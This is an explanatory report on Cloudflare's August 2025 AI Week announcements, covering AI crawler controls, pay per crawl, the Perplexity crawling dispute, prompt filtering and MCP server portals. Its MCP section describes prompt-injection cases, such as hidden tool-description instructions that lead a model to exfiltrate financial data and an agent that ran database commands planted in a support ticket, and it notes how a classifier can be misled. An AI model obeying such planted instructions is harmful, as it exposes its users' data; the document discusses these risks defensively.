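# Cloudflare's AI Week of August 2025: what was announced, how it works and what came of it

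## Cloudflare's position before the week, and the week's programme

AI Week was a series of announcements that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company based in San Francisco, published from August 25 to 29, 2025. Its 22 blog posts covered employers' control over staff use of AI, programs that collect web pages for AI companies, tools for developers, and AI inside Cloudflare's own products. The company already held a Security Week in March and a birthday week in September, but this was its first week on AI. On the landing page, *AI Week 2025* (2025), Cloudflare promised products that would help companies "secure and deliver AI experiences safely".

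### What Cloudflare does

When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their browser normally connects to a Cloudflare machine instead of the site's own server. This machine, called a reverse proxy, sends back a stored copy of the page or fetches the page from the owner's server and passes it on. Website operators use Cloudflare to speed up their pages and block cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Cloudflare estimates that its infrastructure processes about 20% of the world's web traffic, but people use that figure loosely for different quantities. Columbia Journalism Review, in *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025), wrote that Cloudflare "hosts" about 20 percent of the web, and Cloudflare itself has applied the number to traffic and, more recently, to domains.

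A request reaches Cloudflare before it reaches the website, so Cloudflare can apply the owner's rules and let the request through, refuse it or answer with a price. The owner doesn't have to change anything on the server. Cloudflare also handles more than 57 million requests a second on average. According to its July 2025 post on managed robots.txt, its engineers use patterns across that traffic to recognise bots that pretend to be ordinary browsers.

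The company sells a similar service in the other direction. Cloudflare One, its product suite for inspecting and controlling the network traffic of a company's staff, routes employees' requests to outside websites through Cloudflare. The suite follows a security approach called zero trust, which checks every request for identity and permission, even if it comes from inside the network. Much of AI Week concerned two problems on this side of the business, shadow AI and data leaks. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval or knowledge. An employee who pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot causes both problems. Data loss prevention software addresses leaks by looking for confidential material, such as source code or card numbers, in outgoing traffic and blocking it.

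A newer concern is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use tools and read data in other software. A chatbot connected this way can also change records, and a security team may have no list of the connections staff have set up.

For website owners, the week was about AI crawlers, programs that fetch web pages for an AI company to train models, build a search index or answer a user. Sites traditionally instruct crawlers through robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages bots should not fetch. Compliance is voluntary. In mid-2025, Cloudflare found a robots.txt file on about 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains, and only 7.8% of those files disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

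### From Firewall for AI to the July 2025 default

Cloudflare's AI security products go back to March 4, 2024, when Cloudflare (2024) announced that it was developing Firewall for AI, a filter for the prompts that outside users send to a company's own AI application. Molteni, in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, wrote that customers could already use two existing tools, one to limit the rate of requests and another to spot sensitive data in a model's replies, but that the part that would read prompts was still being built. A year later, at Security Week 2025, Cloudflare (2025) opened a public beta that found AI applications on a customer's site and detected personal information, and left further features for later.

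Cloudflare's work on crawlers began in July 2024, when it gave all customers, including non-paying ones, a single switch to block AI bots. (A Cloudflare press release from a year later dates the switch to September 2024, the month it added a free tool for seeing which crawlers visit a site.) In December 2024 it added automatic blocking of crawlers that ignored robots.txt.

Blocking a crawler by name works only if it gives its real name. Crawlers identify themselves in a line of text called the user agent, which anyone can copy. A crawler's network address is a better clue, but several services may share an address, and addresses change. Cloudflare's *Forget IPs* (2025), dated May 15 in the company's blog index, therefore put forward the idea behind Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard in which a bot signs its requests with a cryptographic key. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI had already begun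 signing requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent.

The largest step came on July 1, 2025, which the company named Content Independence Day. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), Matthew Prince, its co-founder and chief executive, argued that for almost thirty years Google had copied websites and sent them visitors in return, whom the owners turned into advertising or subscription income. AI systems, he argued, answer users' questions directly, so those visitors never arrive. Cloudflare measured this with the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a platform's crawlers fetch for each page visit the platform sends back. For June 2025 it put the ratio at about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. The company warned that visits from phone and desktop apps often arrive without a label showing their origin, which would make the AI companies' ratios look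 worse than they are, but even a large correction would leave OpenAI and Anthropic far above Google.

Cloudflare said in a press release on July 1, 2025, that it would ask the owner of every new domain, at sign-up, whether to allow AI crawlers. This was narrower than Prince's description of the change, which was that Cloudflare was "changing the default to block AI crawlers unless they pay creators". It still made a difference for new sites because, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, crawlers had previously been allowed in if the owner did nothing. Sites already on the network kept their settings, but their owners could turn on blocking themselves, as more than a million customers had done by then.

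The block also covered only part of AI traffic. Lee and Becker explained a year later, in *Your site, your rules*, that the preset had blocked single-purpose bots that gathered training data. It did not cover Googlebot, which Cloudflare says collects pages for both search and training. Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare planned a wider default for September 15, 2026, which would also apply to existing free customers who had never changed their settings.

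Cloudflare released two more optional tools the same day, both open to free customers. The first wrote and updated a site's robots.txt file. The second blocked AI bots only on the parts of a site that showed advertising, for owners who wanted AI systems to read their help pages but not their articles. To find the advertising, Cloudflare took the pattern lists that ad blockers use and cut them from more than 40,000 patterns to the 400 most common.

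The third new feature was pay per crawl, which charges crawlers for each page request. It was in private beta from July 1, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025). A site owner sets one price for the whole site and chooses whether to allow, charge or block each crawler. Cloudflare collects the money and pays the publisher. Cloudflare conceded in *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) that if a crawler's operator has no billing arrangement with it, the "charge" setting amounts to a block, except that the refusal tells the operator that access is for sale. The scheme depends on Web Bot Auth, because Cloudflare cannot fairly bill a crawler that anyone can impersonate. Prince also promised a marketplace that would one day price an article by how much it adds to what AI models already know, but he admitted that the company had not fully worked out how to do that.

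### The dispute with Perplexity

On August 4, three weeks before AI Week, Cloudflare published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), accusing Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of evading such controls. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they had blocked its two declared crawlers.

Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, put up a robots.txt file that barred all bots, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's crawlers. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers included details of their content. Cloudflare reported that, once the crawlers were blocked, requests came from a program labelled as Chrome on a Mac, which switched between network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests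 a day, against 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

Perplexity made two points in response, quoted in a reposted copy of The Verge's report updated on August 5. It said its agents are not crawlers in the usual sense, because they fetch a page only when a user asks for something specific. It also said Cloudflare had "confused" its traffic with unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity said it used only occasionally. Perplexity called Cloudflare "more flair than cloud", which PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* (2025) considered a weaker insult than Perplexity did.

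The BrowserBase reply, if true, would invalidate Cloudflare's estimate of volume. It matters less for the test on the new domains, since Perplexity's product did return content from sites that had barred it. The other reply raises a harder problem, because Cloudflare's staff triggered those fetches by asking questions, as any user might. People disagree about whether a site's ban on bots should apply to a program acting for one person. But a program with a good claim to be a user's agent has little reason to disguise its requests as coming from someone's Mac.

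### A middle way, from a company that sells both halves

Cloudflare's *Welcome to AI Week 2025* (2025), published the day before the week began, described executives who faced a choice between "clamping down on all AI usage and bots" and "letting them run wild", and argued that "there needs to be something in between". The company had made the same case to publishers in July, when it presented pay per crawl as a third option between leaving content open to AI crawlers and closing it off. This argument suits Cloudflare's business because the company sells tools for controlling AI use, which employers have little need for if they either ban AI outright or don't mind how staff use it.

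The second half of the pitch was that Cloudflare both secures and runs AI. Besides its security products, the company operates Workers AI, a service that runs AI models on graphics processors (GPUs) in its own network. The welcome post called Cloudflare "one of the few zero trust providers also building out AI infrastructure" and claimed, without a supporting comparison, that no other zero trust provider was keeping pace with AI. Prince went further in Cloudflare's press release of Monday, August 25, 2025, describing it as "the only company today" to combine a zero trust platform, a full set of AI development products and a global network.

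Cloudflare's recap, *AI Week 2025* (2025), sorted the posts under four themes.

| Theme | Posts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI environments and workflows | 6 | Prompt protection; shadow AI reports; confidence scores for AI applications; security scans of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini; MCP server portals; a guide to best practice |
| Protecting original content from misuse by AI | 5 | Crawler traffic by purpose and industry; signed agents; NLWeb site search; AI Crawl Control; data on crawling and referrals |
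| Helping developers build AI experiences | 7 | AI Gateway; Infire; Omni; Leonardo and Deepgram models; voice agents; unsafe-prompt blocking in Firewall for AI; *AI Avenue*, a video series |
| Making Cloudflare better with AI | 4 | Cloudy for threat analysis; Cloudy for email security; network troubleshooting; a comparison of models for removing image backgrounds |

Cloudflare's grouping of the announcements is a little arbitrary. It listed Firewall for AI, a security product, under developer tools, and NLWeb, which makes a site easier for AI agents to read, under protecting content.

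### The developer tools and in-house features

AI Gateway sits between an application and the AI models it calls. Cloudflare had introduced it two years earlier, largely to let developers watch performance and cost, according to *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* by Chen, Kankani and Malden. The August version let developers reach the major providers through one address, with one bill and one secure store for access keys. It also added dynamic routing, which lets developers set rules for which model receives which request.

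Infire and Omni address a problem caused by the layout of Cloudflare's network. The largest cloud companies run AI models on dedicated machines in big central data centres. Cloudflare has smaller sites around the world, and each machine must also serve other kinds of traffic, as its product manager Mari Galicer told Analytics India Magazine. The company had been using vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Its engineers found that vLLM works best on powerful hardware devoted to a single model, and that it left their scattered GPUs partly idle, so they wrote a replacement, Infire, in the programming language Rust.

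In conference slides, Semiglazov (2025) lists complaints about vLLM in Cloudflare's setup, including slow starts and Python's overhead, and reports up to 50% more throughput with Infire. That figure is a best case from the company's side. Cloudflare kept developing Infire, and InfoQ (2026) reported that by May 2026 it could spread a very large model over several GPUs. It can give each GPU a different stage of the model, balanced so that none sits idle, and it can split the work within a stage while keeping traffic between GPUs low. The two methods usually work best together.

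Omni runs several models on one GPU in lightly isolated processes. It over-commits the GPU's memory, allocating the models more in total than the card has, on the expectation that they will not all need their full share at once. This lets Cloudflare offer more models, closer to users, without adding a matching number of GPUs.

That catalogue grew during the week. The hub page, Cloudflare's *Updates and announcements* (2025), lists Leonardo.Ai's image generators Phoenix and Lucid Origin, and Deepgram's speech models Nova 3, which turns speech into text, and Aura 2, which turns text into speech. Voice agents need both speech functions, and in a separate post Cloudflare offered developers components for building agents that reply with little delay.

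NLWeb is an open Microsoft project that lets people and AI agents ask a website questions in ordinary language. Cloudflare combined it with its own AutoRAG service, which retrieves passages from a site's content and uses a model to answer questions from them, and offered the two as a one-click setup.

Cloudy is Cloudflare's AI assistant for its customers' security staff. In email security, a beta feature let it write short explanations of why the system had flagged a message. For Cloudforce One, the company's threat intelligence service, it answered questions about attacks and the groups behind them. A related tool helped administrators find out why an employee's device could not connect to the network.

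## Start of the week: security for companies using AI

On Monday, August 25, Cloudflare released AI prompt protection, a feature that reads what employees type into AI chat sites and can block a message before the site receives it. It is part of the company's data loss prevention software, and at launch it worked with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Older security software has trouble with these sites because their web pages exchange data with the provider's servers through private, undocumented interfaces. According to Cloudflare, an employer who wanted to keep customer data out of ChatGPT previously had to block the site altogether.

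### One prompt's path to ChatGPT

When an employee of a Cloudflare customer asks ChatGPT a question from a work laptop, the request goes first to Cloudflare, which decrypts and identifies it. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes a map of known applications and the actions users can take in each. This request matches the application "ChatGPT" and the action "SendPrompt". Cloudflare had improved the map by buying a company called Kivera. With the map, administrators can write a rule against, say, the "share" action in ChatGPT without working out which web addresses the site uses.

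Once Cloudflare has identified the application, it knows where in the data to find the prompt, the reply and an identifier for the conversation, and its software extracts them. ChatGPT sends its reply a few words at a time as the model generates it, so the software has to join the pieces before it can read them.

Several AI models then sort the prompt by topic. "Content" topics cover what the employee has put in: personal information, passwords and other credentials, source code, customer data or financial information. "Intent" topics cover what the employee wants back, such as malicious code or someone's personal details. In Cloudflare's examples, a prompt that gives the user's home address and asks for the nearest grocery store falls under content, while a prompt that asks for Jane Doe's address and date of birth falls under intent. The second prompt contains little that a conventional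 filter would stop, but it could do real harm if the employer has connected the chatbot to its staff records.

What happens next depends on the employer's policy. Cloudflare's sample policy blocks staff in engineering, marketing, product and finance from asking ChatGPT for personal information. The HR team can still do so, because it may need such details to plan pay.

Finally, Cloudflare can log the prompt and the reply. It encrypts the log with a key the customer supplies, so Cloudflare cannot open it afterwards, but its systems have to read the prompt in plain text to classify it. Investigators can use the conversation identifier to reconstruct a whole exchange. According to Cloudflare's *New DLP topic based detection entries for AI prompt protection* (2025), logging is optional and stores only prompts that trigger a policy, although Cloudflare's launch post described a record of "every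 interaction".

### How far to trust the classifiers

Cloudflare checks prompts with three openly available models. Presidio checks for personal information, Promptguard2 for attempts to manipulate an AI system, and Llama3-70B, a general language model, for a wide range of topics. All three run on Cloudflare's own network, so no other company receives the prompt for checking. They run in parallel, and Cloudflare expected them to respond within a second for 90% of requests. For Llama3-70B, the slowest, it also gave a weaker estimate of under a second for half of requests. The company did not publish measurements from customers' traffic.

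Cloudflare acknowledges that Llama3-70B sometimes ignores its instructions and that a prompt can mislead it. If an employee pastes in a customer's address and adds that it is not personal information, the model may not flag the address. When a model fails to respond or ignores its instructions, the system looks up similar earlier prompts and may reuse their categories. This would not obviously help when the model gives a clear but wrong answer. Presidio, which takes no instructions, might still catch the address. Detecting source code and business plans presumably depends more on Llama3-70B.

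The company said that combining the models improved recall, the share of sensitive prompts the system catches, without making it flag more harmless ones. It gave no accuracy figures, so customers could not tell how many leaks the system would miss. The system is probably more useful against careless employees than against someone determined to take data out, who could reword the prompt or use their own phone.

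In June 2026 Cloudflare let customers add their own topics by describing them in ordinary language. *Define custom topics for AI prompt protection* (2026) gives the example of a secret merger, which the software should recognise even if the employee never writes "merger" or names the companies. The new topics worked with the same four chat tools as at launch, although Cloudflare had said in August 2025 that it was adding more applications.

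### Finding, scanning and rating AI tools

For AI tools outside those four, an employer first has to know that staff use them. *Unmasking the Unseen*, by Kagan and Steinberger, presented the Shadow AI report, which shows which AI services employees visit, who uses each one and how much data they transfer. Cloudflare rebuilt it from an older report on unapproved software, with a filter for AI. The older report struggled with long time periods because Cloudflare's largest customers generate hundreds of millions of rows of usage data a day. Administrators can mark each service as approved, unapproved or in review and set rules for each status, such as blocking file uploads to services in review. The report works only if the company lets Cloudflare decrypt employees' web traffic, which is optional for other uses of the same product.

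The scans of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounts check what a company already stores with those providers. An administrator connects the accounts without installing anything on employees' devices. For ChatGPT, Cloudflare (2025) listed chats and custom assistants that staff have shared publicly, unused access keys, and sensitive data in uploaded files. The Gemini scan mainly finds users without multi-factor authentication and suspended accounts that still hold licences, because Google did not offer an interface for the rest. None of the scans covered prompts at launch. A scan of stored files can find a leak only after someone has uploaded the file, although Cloudflare (2025) promised "real-time visibility" in a press release on August 26.

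The Application Confidence Score, which is meant to save security teams from reading every AI vendor's policies, consists of two scores out of five. The first covers the service in general: security and privacy certificates are worth 1.2 points, data handling, security controls, and security reporting and breach history 1 point each, and the vendor's finances 0.8. The second covers risks specific to generative AI. The vendor's rules on training with users' prompts are worth 2 points. Certification under ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI), access controls, and a model card (which documents a model's limits and testing) are worth 1 point each. Cloudflare (2025) published the method on August 26, with scores of 3.3 and 1.0 for free ChatGPT and 4.3 and 4.0 for ChatGPT Enterprise.

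Cloudflare's software collects vendors' public documents, AI extracts the answers and human analysts check them. Anything a vendor has not published scores zero. The scores therefore reflect a vendor's public commitments, which makes them useful for choosing a supplier, but they are weak evidence of how its product behaves. Cloudflare left out large-scale adversarial testing because it is hard to repeat consistently. It made the scores available on September 23, free to anyone with an account, and said customers would "soon" be able to block applications by score (Cloudflare, 2025).

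### A content filter for a company's own chatbot

Firewall for AI screens prompts, such as those shoppers type into a store's support chatbot. It already checked them for personal information, and during AI Week Radwan and Deschamps announced a second check, for harmful content, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*. The new check uses Llama Guard 3, an open model made for this purpose, which labels each prompt safe or unsafe and sorts unsafe ones into 13 categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. Users can easily get around lists of forbidden words, which are simpler but ignore context. Llama Guard is weak on topics such as elections and defamation, because it has no information about events after its training.

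Cloudflare sends the prompt to all the checks at the same time, so the wait depends on the slowest one and does not grow with each new check. After two seconds it stops waiting and uses only the results it has. This keeps the chatbot responsive, but if Llama Guard runs late, the prompt can go through with no verdict on harmful content. Radwan and Deschamps reported extensive load tests with prompts of many sizes but did not say how often a check ran out of time.

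Customers act on the results with rules like this one:

`If (any(cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories[*] in {"S10" "S12"})) then Log`

S10 and S12 are the codes for hate speech and sexual content. The rule records that such a prompt arrived, without storing its text, and lets it through. Customers can choose "Block" instead to stop these prompts.

At launch the filter checked only what users sent. Radwan and Deschamps cited Microsoft's Tay as an example of a chatbot whose input nobody had moderated. It repeated racist messages after internet trolls fed them to it. But a chatbot can also give a harmful answer to an innocent question. To catch that, a company would need to check replies, which Radwan and Deschamps listed as a major part of their plans.

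Cloudflare made Firewall for AI generally available on March 11, 2026, under the name AI Security for Apps. By then it could also detect prompt injection (text written to make a model disobey its instructions) and topics that customers define themselves. The detection features described in Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) still covered only prompts, not replies, and were available only to Enterprise customers. Any customer could use the part that finds AI applications on their sites. Cloudflare warned that when its software cannot tell which part of a request is the prompt, it scans the whole request and may raise false alarms, such as flagging a customer's name in a field that the AI model never sees.

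### MCP server portals

Cloudflare's *Securing the AI Revolution* describes several ways that connecting a chatbot to company software through MCP can go wrong:

- An attacker can hide instructions in the description of a tool. A model that means to search the web might then also query a financial database and send out the results.
- Staff may rely on insecure MCP servers, the programs that give a model access to other software. Researchers had found hundreds of them exposed to the internet by accident.
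- A model may mistake data for orders. One AI agent with wide permissions ran database commands that someone had written into a support ticket, which compromised the whole database.
- Data may leak between customers. In June 2025 a bug in a collaboration tool's MCP service showed some customers' information to others, and the service went offline for two weeks.

An MCP server portal gives staff a single address instead of a separate one for each server. They sign in with their company account and see only the servers and tools an administrator has approved for them. Cloudflare forwards their requests and logs them in one place.

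The portal offers less protection against hidden instructions, since an approved server can contain them too. At launch, Cloudflare was still planning to add detection for such attacks. When an administrator adds a server, all of its tools are available to staff by default, according to Cloudflare's product documentation, *MCP server portals*. Tools the server's owner adds later normally become available too. Administrators can change this default to allow only the tools they name.

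Cloudflare admitted a bigger gap at launch. Staff could still skip the portal and connect directly to a server unless its author had restricted who could use it. A customer could close this gap for servers on its own Cloudflare domains, but for other servers the customer depended on controls outside Cloudflare's access product. This is hard to reconcile with that Monday's press release, in which Cloudflare said its new visibility would ultimately let "all MCP traffic, regardless of origin" go through its network.

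In April 2026 the company published a design for large organisations, based on how its own staff worked. Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) argues against running MCP servers on employees' machines, where a security team cannot vet or update them. At Cloudflare a central team manages the servers, and tools cannot change data unless someone has explicitly permitted it. Different groups can have different portals, so finance staff, for example, might only be able to read the company's code, while engineers on company laptops can change it.

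To find connections outside the portals, the April design searches employees' web traffic for addresses containing "mcp" and for typical MCP commands. The address search misses servers without "mcp" in their address, and Cloudflare had seen it pick up unrelated services. *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* (Gerstenhaber and Johnson, August 14, 2026) announced a more specific test. Recent versions of the MCP standard require programs to state the protocol version in a header, a labelled line that comes before the content of a web request. Cloudflare now looks for that header, shows administrators which employees use which servers, and lets them block any MCP request that did not come through a portal. *The Network Learned to See Agent Traffic, and It Learned by Guessing* (Lane, 2026) treated this as guesswork. That is a little harsh, because a request with the header is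 very likely to be MCP traffic, though the test may miss MCP requests that lack it.

Cloudflare still cannot detect all MCP use. A server on the employee's own computer may produce no network traffic. Older or non-standard programs may never send the header, and Cloudflare can look for it only in traffic that it decrypts. PPC Land (2026) noted that this leaves out people working on unmanaged laptops, including many contractors. An approved server has to refuse direct connections itself to stop them from bypassing the portal. Since August 2025, Cloudflare has extended portals to servers on a company's private network, where much of its sensitive data sits.

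The topics that Cloudflare's prompt protection uses to classify chatbot prompts also do not work on portal traffic, so customers have to rely on the standard data filters there. Cloudflare's *Changelog* records a 2026 change to the standard source code filter, which now looks only for whole files because partial matches had caused too many false alarms. A few lines of confidential code that an AI agent sends to an outside tool through a portal would therefore probably go undetected.

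### What customers could use, then and now

Cloudflare's Monday press release introduced four new abilities with the phrase "with the availability of all features". The Shadow AI report and the rules for blocking or limiting AI applications were ready, but prompt protection and the MCP controls were in beta. The release's legal notice did mention that the timing of beta and general releases was uncertain. The account scans were not among the four, but Cloudflare's *New CASB integrations for ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2025) confirms that all Cloudflare One customers could use them from August 26.

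| Product | Status in AI Week | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| AI prompt protection | Open beta | No end to the beta in the changelog as of October 2026 |
| Shadow AI report | Available | Available since August 2025 |
| Account scans | Available for settings and files; prompts "coming soon" | Available since August 2025 |
| Application Confidence Score | Scoring method only | Live since September 23, 2025 |
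| Firewall for AI content filter | Beta | Generally available to Enterprise customers since March 11, 2026 |
| MCP server portals | Open beta | No beta label in the November 2026 documentation |
| MCP traffic detection | Not yet announced | Released August 14, 2026; the blocking rule was still experimental |

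## End of the week: rules for crawlers and identity for agents

On Thursday, August 28, Cloudflare's announcements shifted from employers to website owners. It took its dashboard for monitoring AI crawlers out of beta and renamed it from AI Audit to AI Crawl Control. It also let every paying customer respond to chosen crawlers with HTTP 402, "Payment Required", and a message about licensing, as an alternative to refusing them with HTTP 403, "Forbidden".

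*The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*, by Allen, Kini and Whiteside, addresses the case of a regional news site whose archive an AI bot copies in minutes. The site is too small to get the AI company's attention. It can block crawlers and give up any chance of a deal, or admit them in return for the few visitors they send back. A 402 response lets it refuse a crawler while advertising that it is open to a deal.

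### What a 402 response does

A simplified exchange, with an invented news site, looks like this:

```
GET /archive/flood-report HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
User-Agent: GPTBot

HTTP/1.1 402 Payment Required
Content-Type: application/json

{"message": "For a licence, write to rights@news.example"}
```

The crawler gets a contact address instead of the article. The publisher can be paid only if somebody at the AI company notices the message among the crawler's failed requests and writes to the publisher. Allen and colleagues planned to add structured details, such as the content's freshness and terms, that a crawler's software could act on automatically.

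Pay per crawl uses the same code, but its response includes a price that a crawler can accept and pay. In August 2025 it was still in private beta, so most customers could post a notice but not collect a fee.

Allen and colleagues reported that Cloudflare's customers were already sending more than one billion 402 responses on an average day, and took this as a sign of demand for new ways to earn money. The figure counts requests refused because nobody had yet paid, so a crawler that ignores the message and tries a thousand pages adds a thousand to the total. Cloudflare didn't say how many sites sent the responses, whether all of them went to AI crawlers, or how many led to an inquiry. Its network handles 57 million requests a second, so a billion a day is about one request in 5,000.

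### Measuring crawls and visits

Cloudflare also published data on why publishers might want such tools. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), dated August 29, reports that training accounted for 79% of AI crawling in July 2025, up from 72% a year earlier. Crawling for search fell from 26% to 17%, and fetches on behalf of a user rose from 2% to 3.2%. Year-over-year growth in combined AI and search crawling slowed sharply, from 24% in June to 4% in July.

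Cloudflare assigns each bot a purpose based on what its operator discloses and on industry sources, according to the company's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025). It classifies bots with no such information as "undeclared". The method can't detect when an operator collects pages for one stated purpose and uses them for another.

The same August 29 post tracked the crawl-to-refer ratio over seven months:

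| Platform | January 2025 | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 130,330 | 38,065 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,200 | 1,091 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 301 | 195 |
| Microsoft | 39 | 43 | 41 |
| Google | 3.8 | 22.5 | 5.4 |

Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* how Cloudflare counts crawls and referrals. It adds up the requests from all of a platform's bots, and it recognises a referred visit by the Referer header, in which a browser names the site a click came from. It misses app visits that lack this header, which may inflate the ratios by an unknown amount.

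PPC Land therefore treats a published ratio as an upper bound, which goes a bit too far because the count of crawls can also be wrong. It leaves out crawls by bots that hide their identity and includes crawls by impostors using a real crawler's name. Cloudflare warned in August 2025 that Anthropic's crawler was easier to impersonate than most because Anthropic lagged in verification.

A platform's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent can fall because it crawls less or because it sends more visitors. Anthropic's fell by a factor of about 7.5 between January and July. Cloudflare pointed to more referrals, since Claude gained web search with clickable sources in March, which was available to all users by May. This is probably right, because ClaudeBot's crawling sped up in June and the ratio would hardly have kept falling without more visits. But visits rose only from about 0.3 to about 2.6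 per 100,000 pages crawled, still too few to sustain any publisher.

Google's ratio rose almost sixfold by April and then dropped most of the way back, so a comparison of any two months can mislead.

Cloudflare's network-wide averages can also differ greatly from the ratios for one kind of site. In the first week of August 2025, Anthropic's ratio was nearly 50,000 overall but 2,500 for news and publications. OpenAI's was 887 overall and 152 for news, and Perplexity's was 118 overall and 33 for news. A newspaper that quoted Anthropic's network-wide figure in a licensing negotiation would overstate the ratio for news sites about twentyfold. Cloudflare noted that ChatGPT's user-driven fetcher was among the five busiest AI bots on news sites, which suggests that many people were asking about current events. Answers to such questions can include links that bring visitors to the sites, which crawling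 for training data cannot do.

Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights*, a public statistics page, shows the live ratios. In its 2026 account of the ratios, PPC Land reported roughly five pages crawled per referral for Google and thousands for some AI companies. It also gave a range of 118 to nearly 50,000 for July 2026, but Cloudflare published the same numbers for Perplexity and Anthropic in August 2025, so they are probably old.

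In early June 2026, automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* put training at 52% of crawler requests that month, up from 22% in spring 2025. This is compatible with the 79% from the year before, because that figure covered only AI bots, while the 2026 figure also counts crawlers like Googlebot that serve both search and training. Cloudflare's tables for July 2025 imply that AI bots made up about 42% of the combined traffic, which would put training at roughly a third of it. Training's share has probably grown since then, though perhaps by less than the jump from 22% to 52% suggests.

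### How an agent signs its requests

A crawler works for the company that runs it. An agent, such as one that looks for a cheap flight, works for whoever gave it the task, and many site owners want that kind of visitor. Lee, in *The age of agents*, introduced "signed agents" on August 28 as a separate category for them. It relies on Web Bot Auth, the signing method Cloudflare had proposed in May, which works as follows:

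1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in an online directory.
2. Before each request, its software uses the private key to sign the domain name of the site it wants to visit and the address of the directory. It adds a start and end time, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as bot identification.
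3. Cloudflare looks up the public key and checks the signature against it. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.
4. Cloudflare checks whether it has accepted the agent as a signed agent, and applies the site owner's rules.

(Cloudflare's May post has the agent signing with its public key, which must be a slip, since a public key can only check signatures.)

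The signature covers the site's domain but not the page. Anyone who captured a signed request could reuse its signature on other pages of the same site until it expired, which takes five minutes in Cloudflare's sample code. This matters more when money is involved, and in December 2025 Cloudflare began requiring crawlers in pay per crawl to sign their payment header too, so that nobody could change the price or replay the request at a different one (Cloudflare, 2025).

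To qualify as a signed agent, an agent must generally take its directions from an end user, its platform must sign its requests, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the cloud browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also included its own Browser Rendering service. At launch, anyone could look up signed agents in Cloudflare's public directory, but Cloudflare had not yet released the firewall setting that would let Enterprise customers allow or block them as a group. In its data post the next day, Cloudflare described adoption of Web Bot Auth among leading AI crawlers as "still missing".

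A valid signature shows only who sent a request, and sometimes only which intermediary sent it. Browserbase signs for all its customers, so a site can tell that a request came through Browserbase but not who is using it. A ticket tout's agent and a fan's agent can both have valid signatures. Lee and Becker noted in July 2026 that a site owner might trust Stripe, the payments company, without trusting everyone who builds with its tools. They proposed that intermediaries pass along the name of the operator they are working for. That would narrow down who is responsible, but the site would still have to judge what the agent is doing from its behaviour.

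### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Web Bot Auth lets a bot prove its identity, but Cloudflare decides how to treat that bot on its network. It writes the policy, handles applications and keeps the list of verified bots. A new search engine or a student's research crawler that isn't on the list may be shut out of a large part the web without any of the site owners having considered it. Lee and Becker largely confirmed this in 2026, writing that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default and that losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains is "a deterrent with teeth". They also conceded that the system might not work for people who can't safely be identified.

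Cloudflare usually answers that site owners choose. They can override the defaults, and many do make choices. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training while fewer than 1% refuse search. But Cloudflare designs the options and can change what they mean.

It came close to doing so in 2026. Lee and Becker announced in July that from September 15, a customer's block on training would also stop Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for search and training. Sites whose owners had once clicked "Block AI bots" and missed the notice could have vanished from Google's results. Cloudflare backed down. Its *Have it both ways* (2026), published on the day of the deadline, introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training, which writes the owner's refusal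 into robots.txt but lets the three crawlers in for search. Cloudflare switched existing training blocks to this setting. Owners can still shut the three out by choosing "Block".

Cloudflare calls the three crawlers "Accountable". As Rijo pointed out, their owners still receive the pages and could break their promise not to train on them. Microsoft doesn't expect Bing to follow the new rule until early 2027. Meanwhile, Cloudflare blocks the separate training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI on the same sites. Lee and Becker had complained in July that combined crawlers give established search companies an unfair advantage. The September compromise leaves much of that advantage in place, and Cloudflare evidently has much less power over Google than over small bot operators.

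The defaults have also become more detailed. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that ad-funded sites now disallow AI training by default. *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* (Manic, 2026) objected that Cloudflare generates robots.txt from three settings, for search, agents and training, which don't allow a different policy for each crawler. A publisher that has a licence agreement with one AI company and is suing another needs a separate policy for each company's crawlers.

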